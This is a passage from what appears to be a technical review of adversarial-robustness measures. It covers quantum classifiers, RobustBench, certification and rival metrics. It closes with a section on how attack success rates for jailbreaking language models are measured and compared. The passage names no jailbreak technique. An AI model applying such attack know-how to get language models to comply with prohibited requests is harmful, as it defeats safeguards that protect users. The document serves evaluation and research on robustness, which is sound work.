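| M3 | 1/20 | 7.7 | 14.0 | 8.2 | 56.4 | 8.4 |
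| F1 | 1 | 42.1 | 49.9 | 44.2 | 65.5 | 49.9 |
| F2 | 1/10 | 31.8 | 36.2 | 33.1 | 52.6 | 35.8 |
| F3 | 1/20 | 22.3 | 30.6 | 23.7 | 67.3 | 26.0 |

M3 has the lowest error rate under the ℓ2 attack, but M2 has the lowest under the state attack. On Fashion-MNIST, F3 is the best of the three under the ℓ2 attack and the worst under the state attack. Its 1.8-point gap to F1 could be due to the choice of test images, but the other gaps are too large for that.

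All six classifiers have higher error rates under the state attack, mainly because its limit is looser. A trace distance of 0.1 permits an ℓ2 change of about 0.9 on a typical digit, more than twice the 0.39 allowed in the ℓ2 attack. The higher rates are therefore not evidence that quantum states are easier to attack than images. In these experiments, every altered state also encodes some altered image, so the two attacks differ only in how the change is measured.

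The change in ranking probably comes from the temperature. Li and colleagues observed that classifiers trained at lower temperatures have outputs closer together. A change within a trace distance of 0.1 can shift the difference between two outputs by up to 0.4, and training at t = 1/20 does little to increase the difference beyond that. Close outputs also take more runs to distinguish on real hardware. If the two highest are near zero and differ by 0.01, the tester needs about 80,000 runs before the difference is twice its standard error.

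For the classifiers trained at t = 1, the attacks added horizontal strokes to a 0 and sleeves to a T-shirt. Changes like these could eventually alter the correct label, but the comparison with the estimated minimum assumes that no permitted change does.

### How the estimated minimum works

Li and colleagues adapted Mahloujifar and colleagues' method for finding an error region that grows as little as possible when the attacker can move inputs by ε. They built the region from 20 balls, each containing every input within some radius r of a data point. At each step, they added the ball that took in the fewest extra points when expanded. They then measured the region and its expansion on separate data.

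For ℓ2 distance, a ball of radius r expands to radius r + ε. Trace distances do not add in this way, but the angles behind them do. If two pure states have an inner product of size cos θ, their trace distance is sin θ. A ball of radius r = sin θᵣ therefore expands, under an attack of strength ε = sin θ_ε, to the radius

r′ = sin(θᵣ + θ_ε) = r√(1 − ε²) + ε√(1 − r²).

For r = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the new radius is 0.584 instead of 0.6. The formula applies only while the angles add up to at most 90 degrees. Beyond that, the expanded ball contains every state, but the formula would give a radius below 1.

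All six classifiers have error rates above their estimated minimum, which Li and colleagues present as support for the estimates. This is a weak test, because for M3 under the ℓ2 attack the estimate is 8.2% and the clean error is already 7.7%, so an attack that caused errors on only another 1% of images would put the error rate above the estimate. The estimates, like those of Mahloujifar and colleagues, are also not guaranteed to be lower limits.

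The paper also compares the classifiers by dividing each error rate by its estimated minimum, so a lower ratio means a classifier closer to the best possible. On MNIST, the ratio rises from 1.37 for M1 to 1.71 for M3 under the ℓ2 attack, and from 2.01 to 6.71 under the state attack. The paper says that the rising ratio at lower temperatures suggests more robustness, which contradicts its own explanation of the ratio. It also says that the ratio falls as clean error falls, but its table shows the ratio mostly rising.

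The ratio can mislead even when read correctly, because the same gap gives a larger ratio when the minimum is smaller. Under the ℓ2 attack, M1 is 10.3 percentage points above its minimum and M3 is 5.8 above its own, so M3 is closer to its minimum by difference but M1 is closer by ratio. Under the state attack, M3 is further from its minimum than M1 is by both measures.

Adversarial error comes closest to clean error for F2 under the ℓ2 attack, at 36.2% against 33.1%. Li and colleagues take results like this as evidence that quantum models are inherently robust. But F2 misclassifies nearly a third of unmodified images, and the experiment includes no classical network for comparison. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean error of 1.2%, far below the 7.7% of the best quantum model here.

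### Does vulnerability grow with the number of qubits?

Quantum classifiers may be useful because a state of n qubits has 2ⁿ amplitudes, but such a large state space can also make attacks easier. The clearest results are for states drawn uniformly at random from all pure states of n qubits.

A quantum classifier can label a state by whether 0 or 1 is the more probable result of measuring one qubit. For a random state of n qubits, the two probabilities typically differ by about 1/√2ⁿ, which is 0.03 for 10 qubits and 0.001 for 20, so a tiny change to the state is enough to reverse the label. Liao and colleagues prove a similar result for every classifier that does not give nearly all states the same label. They use the prediction-change definition because most quantum states have no correct label.

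They state that the change a classifier can withstand, measured by the trace norm, shrinks at least as fast as 1/2ⁿ. The one-qubit classifier contradicts this. With 20 qubits, half of all random states have an output above 0.00066 in absolute value, and reversing such an output requires a change with a trace norm of at least that much. But the stated limit for keeping the risk at 50% is about 0.00001. The theorem they derive this limit from instead gives a rate of 1/√2ⁿ, which fits the example. Since both rates are exponential, the practical conclusion is the same.

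A classifier with such small outputs would hardly work even without an attacker. The tester would need more than two million runs per input to reduce the standard error to the size of an output of 0.00066.

Because real data are not random states, Liao and colleagues study images that a smooth generator produces from a list of normally distributed numbers, with one qubit per pixel and angle encoding. Smooth means that a small change to the numbers causes only a small change to the image. If no class contains more than half the data, a move of length 1.36 in the space of those numbers is enough to change the prediction for at least half of all inputs. This length does not depend on how many numbers the generator uses or on the number of qubits. The generator and the encoding determine how far the quantum state moves.

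Suppose the generator turns such a move into a total brightness change of 1, spread evenly over n pixels. The trace distance between the two encoded images is

√(1 − cos²ⁿ(π/2n)),

which is 0.47 for 10 qubits and 0.05 for 1,000. A hundred times as many qubits reduces the distance by a factor of only about ten, because it shrinks as 1/√n.

This result removes an argument for extreme vulnerability, but it does not show that any particular classifier is robust. It puts an upper limit on the change a classifier can withstand, and real classifiers may fail well below it. Liao and colleagues note that some classical networks withstand only changes 10 to 100 times smaller than a similar limit allows. The limit also depends on the generator, so a less smooth generator would need its own calculation.

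### Proving that a state is safe

Exact verification is a simpler kind of problem for a quantum classifier than for a neural network if the attacker can change the state freely. Each outcome's probability is a linear function of the input state, so the states that give a particular wrong class at least as high a probability as the correct one form a convex set, and a search for the closest of them cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Guan and Ying find the closest state for each wrong class by semidefinite programming, a standard method for such problems, and take the smallest distance.

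The program is hard to solve for many qubits because it describes a state of n qubits by a matrix with 2ⁿ rows and columns, or 1,024 of each for 10 qubits and over a million of each for 20. It also requires an exact description of the circuit, including its noise. If the attacker can change only the image, the result is still safe but may be too pessimistic, because the closest harmful state may not encode any image.

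A cheaper test uses only the measured probabilities. If the predicted class has probability p₁ and the next most probable class has p₂, the label cannot change within an infidelity of

R = ½(√p₁ − √p₂)².

For p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, R is 0.1, which corresponds to a trace distance of 0.32 for pure states. This limit is exact when the classifier directly measures one qubit in a pure state, because rotating the qubit by that much makes the two outcomes equally likely. In a larger circuit, the closest adversarial state may be further away.

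The tester estimates the probabilities from counts over repeated runs, so the estimate has to allow for shot noise. If 800 of 1,000 runs give the predicted class, the 99.9% lower confidence limit on p₁ is about 0.76, and using it instead of 0.8 lowers R from 0.1 to about 0.07.

*Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much change a classifier can withstand. For each wrong class, it identifies final states for which the measurement makes that class more likely than the predicted one, then projects onto the space of such states to obtain the limit. This space depends only on the measurement, so it is the same for every input and circuit.

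Guan and Ying define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified states that are also proved or known to be safe. If a classifier gets 80 of 100 states right and 60 of those are safe, their robust accuracy is 75%. If robust accuracy were instead defined as one minus the adversarial error rate, it would be 60%.

### A 20-qubit experiment

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor*, ran a circuit with 40 layers and 181 adjustable angles on 20 qubits of a 72-qubit processor. One task was to distinguish handwritten Qs from Ts, with 169 pixels of each image encoded as rotation angles. The other was to tell whether a 20-qubit state had undergone a large or a small rotation. Before any attack, test accuracy was 96% on the letters and 100% on the quantum states.

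To save runs, the researchers' attack, Mask-FGSM, changes only the pixels with the largest average gradient magnitudes. Over 20 images, the top 15% of pixels accounted for about 90% of the total magnitude. Attacking only these pixels reduces the gradient calculation from 169 pixels to about 25 and excludes entries that are mostly noise. In a 12-qubit simulation, attacking the top 25% of pixels worked almost as well as attacking all of them.

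For ten inputs per task, the researchers increased the perturbation until the classifier's two answers were equally likely and measured how far the output had moved. The infidelity averaged about 0.003 above the lower limit R, so they conclude that the attack is nearly optimal.

The measurement does not fully support this conclusion, because Zhang and colleagues measured infidelity on the single output qubit, not on the 20-qubit input. For one qubit in a nearly pure state, rotating the output directly towards the decision boundary gives an infidelity of almost exactly R, no matter how much the image had to change. An inefficient attack that changed the pixels ten times as much could show the same small gap. The lower limit also holds for the input, because a circuit cannot move two states further apart. The measured upper limit does not carry over, because the input states may be much further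 apart than the outputs.

### A robustness score that counts no errors

Zhang and colleagues compared classifiers by a robustness score rather than the adversarial error rate. For each input, they measured how much the attack changed the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divided the change by the attack strength to get a sensitivity S. The score is the average of 1/(1 + eˢ) over all inputs. A classifier that ignores its input has S = 0 and scores 0.5, which is higher than any score in the experiment.

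After ordinary training, the quantum classifier scored 0.0089 on the letters, more than 64 times the score of a small classical network. The ratio is this large mostly because of the formula. If every image had the same sensitivity S, a score of 0.0089 would mean S = 4.7 and a score 64 times lower would mean S = 8.9, so the classical network would be less than twice as sensitive.

The classical network also had only two units in its hidden layer and received images of 81 pixels instead of 169, although it had about as many parameters (167) as the quantum circuit. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, without noise, between simulated three-qubit circuits and classical networks at ten matched sizes. The quantum classifier scored higher at five sizes and the classical one at the other five.

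Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage on hardware to noise, citing the noiseless scores, which are mostly between 0.06 and 0.11, far below the 0.33 that the hardware reached after adversarial training. If the simulated networks had ordinary training, their scores should instead be compared with the hardware's 0.0089 under ordinary training, which is lower than every simulated score. That would count against the noise explanation, although the circuits also differ in size and design.

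Adversarial training raised the score on the letters from 0.0089 to 0.330, while accuracy on unmodified letters fell to 88%. Accuracy on altered letters was 87%, but the team had made the 200 altered examples in advance and reused them in training. The classifier therefore learned to resist those examples, but a new attack on it might cause more errors. In preliminary simulations, Li and colleagues found that adversarial training had negligible benefit.

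### Robust classifiers or weak attacks?

Hardware noise can make a quantum classifier appear robust without changing any of its answers. The simplest model is depolarising noise, which has some probability of replacing the state with a completely random one. For a two-class classifier that measures one qubit, this multiplies every output by the same number between 0 and 1, so each output keeps its sign and the predicted class stays the same.

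Suppose a noiseless classifier outputs 0.6 on an image and −0.2 after an attack. If noise shrinks both outputs to a tenth, they become 0.06 and −0.02. The label still changes, so the adversarial error is the same. But the change in the log-odds falls from 1.79 to 0.16, so the sensitivity in Zhang and colleagues' score drops by a factor of 11. The gradient also shrinks, so an attacker needs about 100 times as many runs to measure it with the same relative precision.

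Zhang and colleagues use this noise model to show that noise lowers sensitivity, which they describe as gradient masking. They say the effect results from the hardware and is not an unconditional advantage of quantum algorithms. In their model, noise leaves every exact label unchanged, so it cannot lower the true adversarial error. Real hardware noise is less uniform and could change some labels in either direction.

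The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) presents adding depolarising noise as a defence because it gives a robustness guarantee that doesn't depend on the details of the model. Although such a guarantee may be easier to calculate, the noise doesn't make the one-qubit classifier any safer, because the distance to the nearest harmful state stays the same when the noise is added.

Undirected changes to the state are also a weak test. In a ten-qubit system, moving the state by 0.1 in a random direction typically shifts the output of one qubit by about 0.004, while the best direction can shift it by nearly 0.2. Depolarising noise, which favours no direction, would not change the answer of a one-qubit classifier. Li and colleagues' gradient-based attack on the state raised M3's error rate from 7.7% to 56.4%. Catak and colleagues report that their classifiers were not equally vulnerable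 to classical perturbations and perturbations of the quantum state. Such a difference is evidence about the classifiers only if the tester searched equally hard for the worst perturbation of each kind.

Low error rates under transferred attacks are just as hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantum classifiers resisted images made to fool classical networks, which suggested a possible quantum advantage. But as with transfer between classical networks, such images can fail to fool a classifier even when other changes to the input would.

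A simulation could test whether noise is preventing the attack from finding harmful changes in the 20-qubit experiment. Twenty qubits have about a million amplitudes, few enough for an ordinary computer to calculate exact gradients without shot noise. A tester could run PGD on the simulated circuit, submit the altered letters to the real processor and run each one enough times to get a reliable label. If these letters caused more errors than letters made with gradients measured on the hardware, the noise had been weakening the attack. If they did not, the tester would still have to check that the simulation matches the real circuit closely enough, for example by comparing their labels on unmodified letters.

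## Why the measure became standard and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues call the adversarial error rate the most commonly used performance metric in quantum machine learning, but they give no count to support this. Next to their formal definition, they call it only "one of the most commonly used" metrics. The 20-qubit experiment used its own robustness score instead.

### How common is it?

*Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (Kustiawan and Ghauth, 2026) reviews 53 experimental studies published between 2020 and 2026. Most of the studies concerned evasion attacks, and the main measures of robustness were accuracy degradation and attack success rate. Formal certification was less common. The review's summary does not give the number of studies that used each measure.

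Accuracy degradation is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is the same as the adversarial error rate minus the clean error. A classifier with a clean error of 4% that loses 40 percentage points of accuracy under attack has an adversarial error rate of 44%. Readers can convert either of the two common quantum measures into the adversarial error rate if the study also reports the clean error.

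*Adversarial Learning in the Quantum Era* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, describes six studies of attacks on the inputs of quantum classifiers. It gives every result as an accuracy, a loss of accuracy or a rate of misclassification, but some of these figures are not comparable. In one study, researchers altered 50 medical images, and the classifier misclassified all of them. They then added nine altered images to an ordinary test set and reported accuracies of 92% and 91% for two versions of the classifier. Those percentages mostly reflect the unaltered images, and adding more altered ones would have lowered them.

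In classical machine learning, papers on defences and papers on attacks tend to report different forms of the same count. Bunzel (2026) writes in *VanillaBench* that most evaluations of a new defence report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) finds that researchers often measure an attack by its success rate or by the classifier's confidence scores. According to Siedel and colleagues, evaluations of defences rarely report the average minimal adversarial distance.

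These descriptions come from people who know the literature, but none is based on a count of papers. There are also exceptions, such as *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compared 18 image classifiers by attack success rate, size of the change, transfer between networks and an estimate called CLEVER, but not by adversarial error rate. The evidence supports the claim that most studies count errors at a fixed limit in some form, but it doesn't establish whether the adversarial error rate itself is the most common measure, in quantum or in classical work.

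### From the smallest change to a fixed limit

The first measure was how far an input had to be changed to produce a wrong label. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest such change, and reported the average distortion needed to reduce a network's accuracy to zero. An attack with no limit on the size of the change eventually succeeds on almost every input, so its success rate is not very informative. Carlini and colleagues still advise testers to report the size of the change for such attacks.

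A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes every image by the same amount, ε. The only result that varies between images is whether the label changes, so they reported error rates at a stated ε.

PGD doesn't look for the smallest change either. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, leaves PGD out of its comparison of average distances for this reason. PGD became the usual attack, and testers could get the error rate at a fixed ε directly from it. This probably did as much to make that rate the standard measure as any argument about which measure is best.

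### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues then made the fixed limit part of training. Their objective is

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over random inputs and labels from the distribution D, and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause on one input. The outer minimum is the choice of parameters θ that makes the average of these losses as low as possible.

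With the 0-or-1 loss described earlier, the average inside the minimum is the true adversarial error. Training can't use that loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it uses the usual loss, −log p, instead. For each batch of training images, the algorithm runs PGD to find changes to the images that produce a high loss, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to θ, and adjusts θ to reduce the loss.

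The two quantities are linked by an inequality. When a classifier gives a wrong label, some other class is at least as probable as the correct one, so p is at most one half and −log p is at least 0.693. Therefore

true adversarial error ≤ average worst-case loss / 0.693.

An average worst-case loss of 0.2, for example, guarantees an adversarial error of at most 29% on the same inputs. This guarantee holds only for the true maximum loss, and PGD may find a lower value. Still, reducing the training loss now lowered an upper bound on the adversarial error that researchers reported at the same ε.

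### RobustBench

Croce and colleagues set up the leaderboard because the field had more than 3,000 papers and it was often unclear which defences worked. They accept a network only if it generally has non-zero gradients with respect to its input, always gives the same output for the same input, and runs no optimisation loop while classifying. They exclude other defences because these often just make gradient attacks harder, though they acknowledge that some, such as randomized smoothing, offer real guarantees.

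The RobustBench table lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known robust accuracy, which determines the ranking. The best known figure is lower than the AutoAttack figure when somebody has found a stronger attack.

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The other rows below come from the May 2026 list of downloadable networks, which omits some leaderboard entries.

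| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Adversarial error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 26.29% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 15.03% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 57.34% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 40.32% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The ImageNet leader is a network called MIMIR Swin-L.

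On the first row's task, Mądry and colleagues' network has an adversarial error rate of 55.96%, so the best rate has fallen by more than half since their work. The newest entries in the CIFAR-10 table date from 2024, and later papers may report better results that nobody has submitted. All ten leading networks use at least 20 million synthetic training images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The ranking therefore reflects data and computing power as well as training methods.

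The second-ranked network shows why the best known figure matters. Its developers added an operation called MeanSparse to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. But an attack that used a differentiable substitute for the operation reduced it to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the original network's accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse as the most robust network.

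*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) independently checked the ImageNet figures by remeasuring networks from the list on 1,000 images, instead of the 5,000 in the standard ImageNet test. For eleven networks that appear in both, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.5 to 2.0 points higher in the new measurement. Clean accuracy was also higher for all eleven, so the smaller sample was probably slightly easier. This hardly affected the networks' order, because they were all tested on the same images.

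The choice of attack sometimes changed the ranking. Under 100 steps of PGD, a WideResNet-50-2 had 48.4% accuracy and an XCiT-S12 had 46.0%, but under AutoAttack they had 42.4% and 43.1%. The 0.7-point gap under AutoAttack is too small to establish which network is better, but the WideResNet led under PGD only because PGD missed more of its errors.

### Why an error rate is convenient

Computing an error rate requires only the classifier's predicted labels and an ordinary labelled test set, so a tester can do it for a neural network, a decision tree or a quantum circuit, although the attack may need more access. Certification methods usually need access to the model's internals or thousands of extra runs.

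The adversarial error rate also has the same unit as clean error, so users can combine the two. Suppose an attacker alters a fraction q of the inputs. With clean error c and adversarial error a, the overall error rate is

(1 − q)c + qa.

The undefended CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a clean error of 5.22% and an adversarial error of 100%. The leading robust network has a clean error of 6.32% and an adversarial error of 26.29%. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of the inputs.

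This comparison depends heavily on the choice of ordinary network. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best clean accuracy of any ordinary CIFAR-10 network. If an attack fools that network on every image, the break-even point rises to about 7.3%. Bunzel argues that papers on defences hide the loss of clean accuracy by leaving out the ordinary baseline. Across 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with a published baseline for the same architecture, clean accuracy averaged 7.9 points below the baseline. Some of that gap may come from other differences in training.

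### Rival measures on the ten points

The table compares the two classifiers from the earlier ten-point example on the main alternatives to the adversarial error rate. One has its boundary at 0 and the other at −0.14.

| Measure | Boundary at 0 | Boundary at −0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 10% | 20% |
| Adversarial error rate, ε = 0.1 | 30% | 20% |
| Average minimal adversarial distance | 0.438 | 0.430 |
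| Average certified radius, smoothing with σ = 0.1 | about 0.22 | about 0.22 |
| Average CLEVER score, if the class score is linear | 0.438 | 0.430 |
| Error under random shifts of up to 0.1 | 13.5% | 16% |

The second classifier is better only on the adversarial error rate. It has fewer inputs within 0.1 of a mistake, but it misclassifies more inputs when there is no attack.

**Average minimal adversarial distance** doesn't require choosing ε, but inputs far from the boundary can raise the average while others remain vulnerable. Moving one input from a distance of 0.9 to 1.9 would raise the first classifier's average by 0.1 without making any other input harder to attack. The average also depends on the measure of distance and the scale of the inputs, so users can't compare it with clean error. A real attack may fail to find the smallest adversarial change, in which case the measured average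 is too high.

Some papers, such as *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, average the distance only over successful attacks. This can make a weak attack look better than a stronger one. An attack that fools the first classifier only on the inputs 0.05 and −0.08 has an average distance of 0.065, while a stronger attack that finds the smallest change for all nine initially correct inputs has an average of 0.487.

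A **certified radius** also covers future attacks, but it may be much shorter than the distance to the nearest error. In the example, smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 0.32, so all the distant inputs get nearly the same radius and the two averages are almost equal.

**CLEVER** estimates a safe distance without running an attack. As Siedel and colleagues explain, it samples points around an input in batches and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a distribution to those maxima to estimate the steepest slope nearby. Dividing the gap between the two class scores by that slope gives a distance within which the label should not change. Because the slope is an estimate, the distance is not guaranteed to be safe.

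With a linear score, the slope is the same everywhere, so CLEVER is exact. If the first classifier computed x³ instead of x, CLEVER's result would change even though every label stayed the same. At x = 0.5, with samples up to 0.5 away, the gap is 0.125 and the steepest slope is 3, so CLEVER gives about 0.04 instead of 0.5. Gradient masking can mislead CLEVER too. If the classifier returned only +1 or −1, every gradient would be zero, and CLEVER would rate even the input at 0.05 as safe throughout the sampled region.

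**Error under random changes** takes little computation to measure and suits a user who worries about sensor noise. *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* lists a related measure, probabilistic robustness, as a deliberate move away from the worst case. Even in one dimension, random shifts reveal only some of the errors an attacker can find. Experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that the gap is far larger for images.

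### One limit and one kind of change

Critics object that a single ε is arbitrary. In 2019, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* recommended plotting error against ε, which answers the objection, but only for one measure of distance. MultiRobustBench tests nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. These include colour changes and elastic distortions as well as the usual distance-limited attacks. It ranks average and worst-case performance separately.

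*Auto-ART* reports that, in the worst case over these attacks, the tested models did worse than random guessing. This may be partly due to the largest attack strengths, at which any classifier would do poorly.

A low adversarial error rate at one perturbation limit doesn't guarantee a low error rate under natural changes either. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The undefended network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained networks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption, so fog is an unfavourable case for it.

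### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that few real attackers have to keep a change too small to see. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. An attacker who may choose any starting image can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to state what a real attacker wants and can do before choosing a limit on the change.

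One reply is that error measured under a small limit ε still gives useful information about stronger attackers. If an attacker can make every change within ε and others besides, the true adversarial error at ε is a lower bound on the error that attacker can cause. A high rate therefore shows that the classifier is vulnerable to that attacker, but it could still be vulnerable if the rate is low. The reply does not hold for attackers who cannot make precise changes, such as someone who can only put a sticker on a sign.

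Croce and colleagues instead reply that this kind of robustness is useful outside security. They cite work that uses robust networks to transfer learning to new tasks, make decisions easier to interpret and improve accuracy on new data. These uses are a good reason to study small changes, but they do not make the error rate a measure of security.

### Mistakes that matter more than others

The adversarial error rate gives every mistake the same weight. Consider a malware detector tested on 900 clean files and 100 infected ones. If an attacker gets 98 of the infected files past it and leaves the clean files alone, the adversarial error rate is 9.8%. The detector is almost useless, but the rate is low because most of the test files are ones no attacker would alter.

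The tester can fix this by attacking and counting only the infected files, which gives 98%. More generally, each error can have a cost that depends on the correct label and the label given:

average cost = (1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ of cost(yᵢ, f(x′)).

The adversarial error rate gives every mistake a weight of 1, so it is the ordinary error rate under the best attack. If the weights differ, somebody must decide how much worse one mistake is than another, and the attacker must look for the error with the highest weight instead of the easiest one to cause. Results from different groups are then harder to compare, which is probably why benchmarks keep equal weights.

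Averages can also hide a weak class in a balanced test set. With ten classes of equal size, an error rate of 26.3% could mean 20% for nine of them and 83% for the tenth. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 67% on cars and 17% on cats. The attack widened a gap that already existed on clean images, where accuracy was 93% on cars and 65% on cats.

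Reporting a rate for each class requires no extra testing, because the tester already has the result for every image. However, the class rates are less precise than the overall rate. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so the standard error at a rate of 26% is about 1.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the whole test set.

### Fitting the benchmark

Because a public ranking rewards developers for doing well on its particular test, they may tune a defence until AutoAttack fails without making harmful changes any rarer. Croce and colleagues anticipated this and invite other researchers to submit stronger attacks. This has changed several results. One network on RobustBench contains a component that computes its output by following an equation through time. The network's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers attacked the ordinary network it was built on and reused the altered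 images. For the k-Winners-Take-All network, many restarts of Square Attack helped reduce robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

Corrections like these depend on somebody attacking a particular entry. When an entry's AutoAttack accuracy matches its best known accuracy, the network may be robust, or nobody may have tried another attack. As with certified training, developers who tune on the shared test images also get slightly inflated figures. A fresh test set would reveal this inflation, but detecting a defence that was tuned to AutoAttack requires a stronger attack.

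### What official documents require

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is voluntary guidance on terms, attacks and defences. It prescribes no ε and no maximum adversarial error rate.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must also address attacks that include inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify how to measure robustness or what level is enough, but it tasks the European Commission with encouraging benchmarks and measurement methods. Siedel and colleagues, writing about the proposed version of the law, saw a lack of standard methods for measuring robustness and suggested the minimal adversarial distance as a more informative measure.

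A provider could use an adversarial error rate as evidence under Article 15, but would still have to explain why the chosen limit and attack fit the system's use. Citing a position on a public leaderboard would not explain this.

### Success rates for language models

Researchers also report attack success rates for language models, usually as the share of prohibited requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Unlike the measure of the same name for image classifiers, this one has no agreed distance limit on what the attacker may write. It also has no test-set labels that determine whether a free-text answer counts as a failure, so a person or another model has to judge each answer.

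Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that newer adversarial problems are less clearly defined than small changes to images, and harder to evaluate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement*, examine when two attack success rates can be compared, and find that many published comparisons use rates that measure different things.

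The reported error rate depends partly on how many attempts a study allows. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently 5% of the time, a study that allows one attempt reports 5%, while a study that allows 20 and counts any success reports 64%. The rate also depends on how accurately the judge identifies harmful answers. If 5% of answers are truly harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, the reported rate is 14%, nearly three times the real one. The choice of requests matters too, because a set with many mild requests is easier to attack than a set of severe ones.

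Two rates are comparable only if the studies used the same requests, rules for the attacker, number of attempts and criteria for judging the results. Even then, a low rate can result from a weak attack, as it can for image classifiers.
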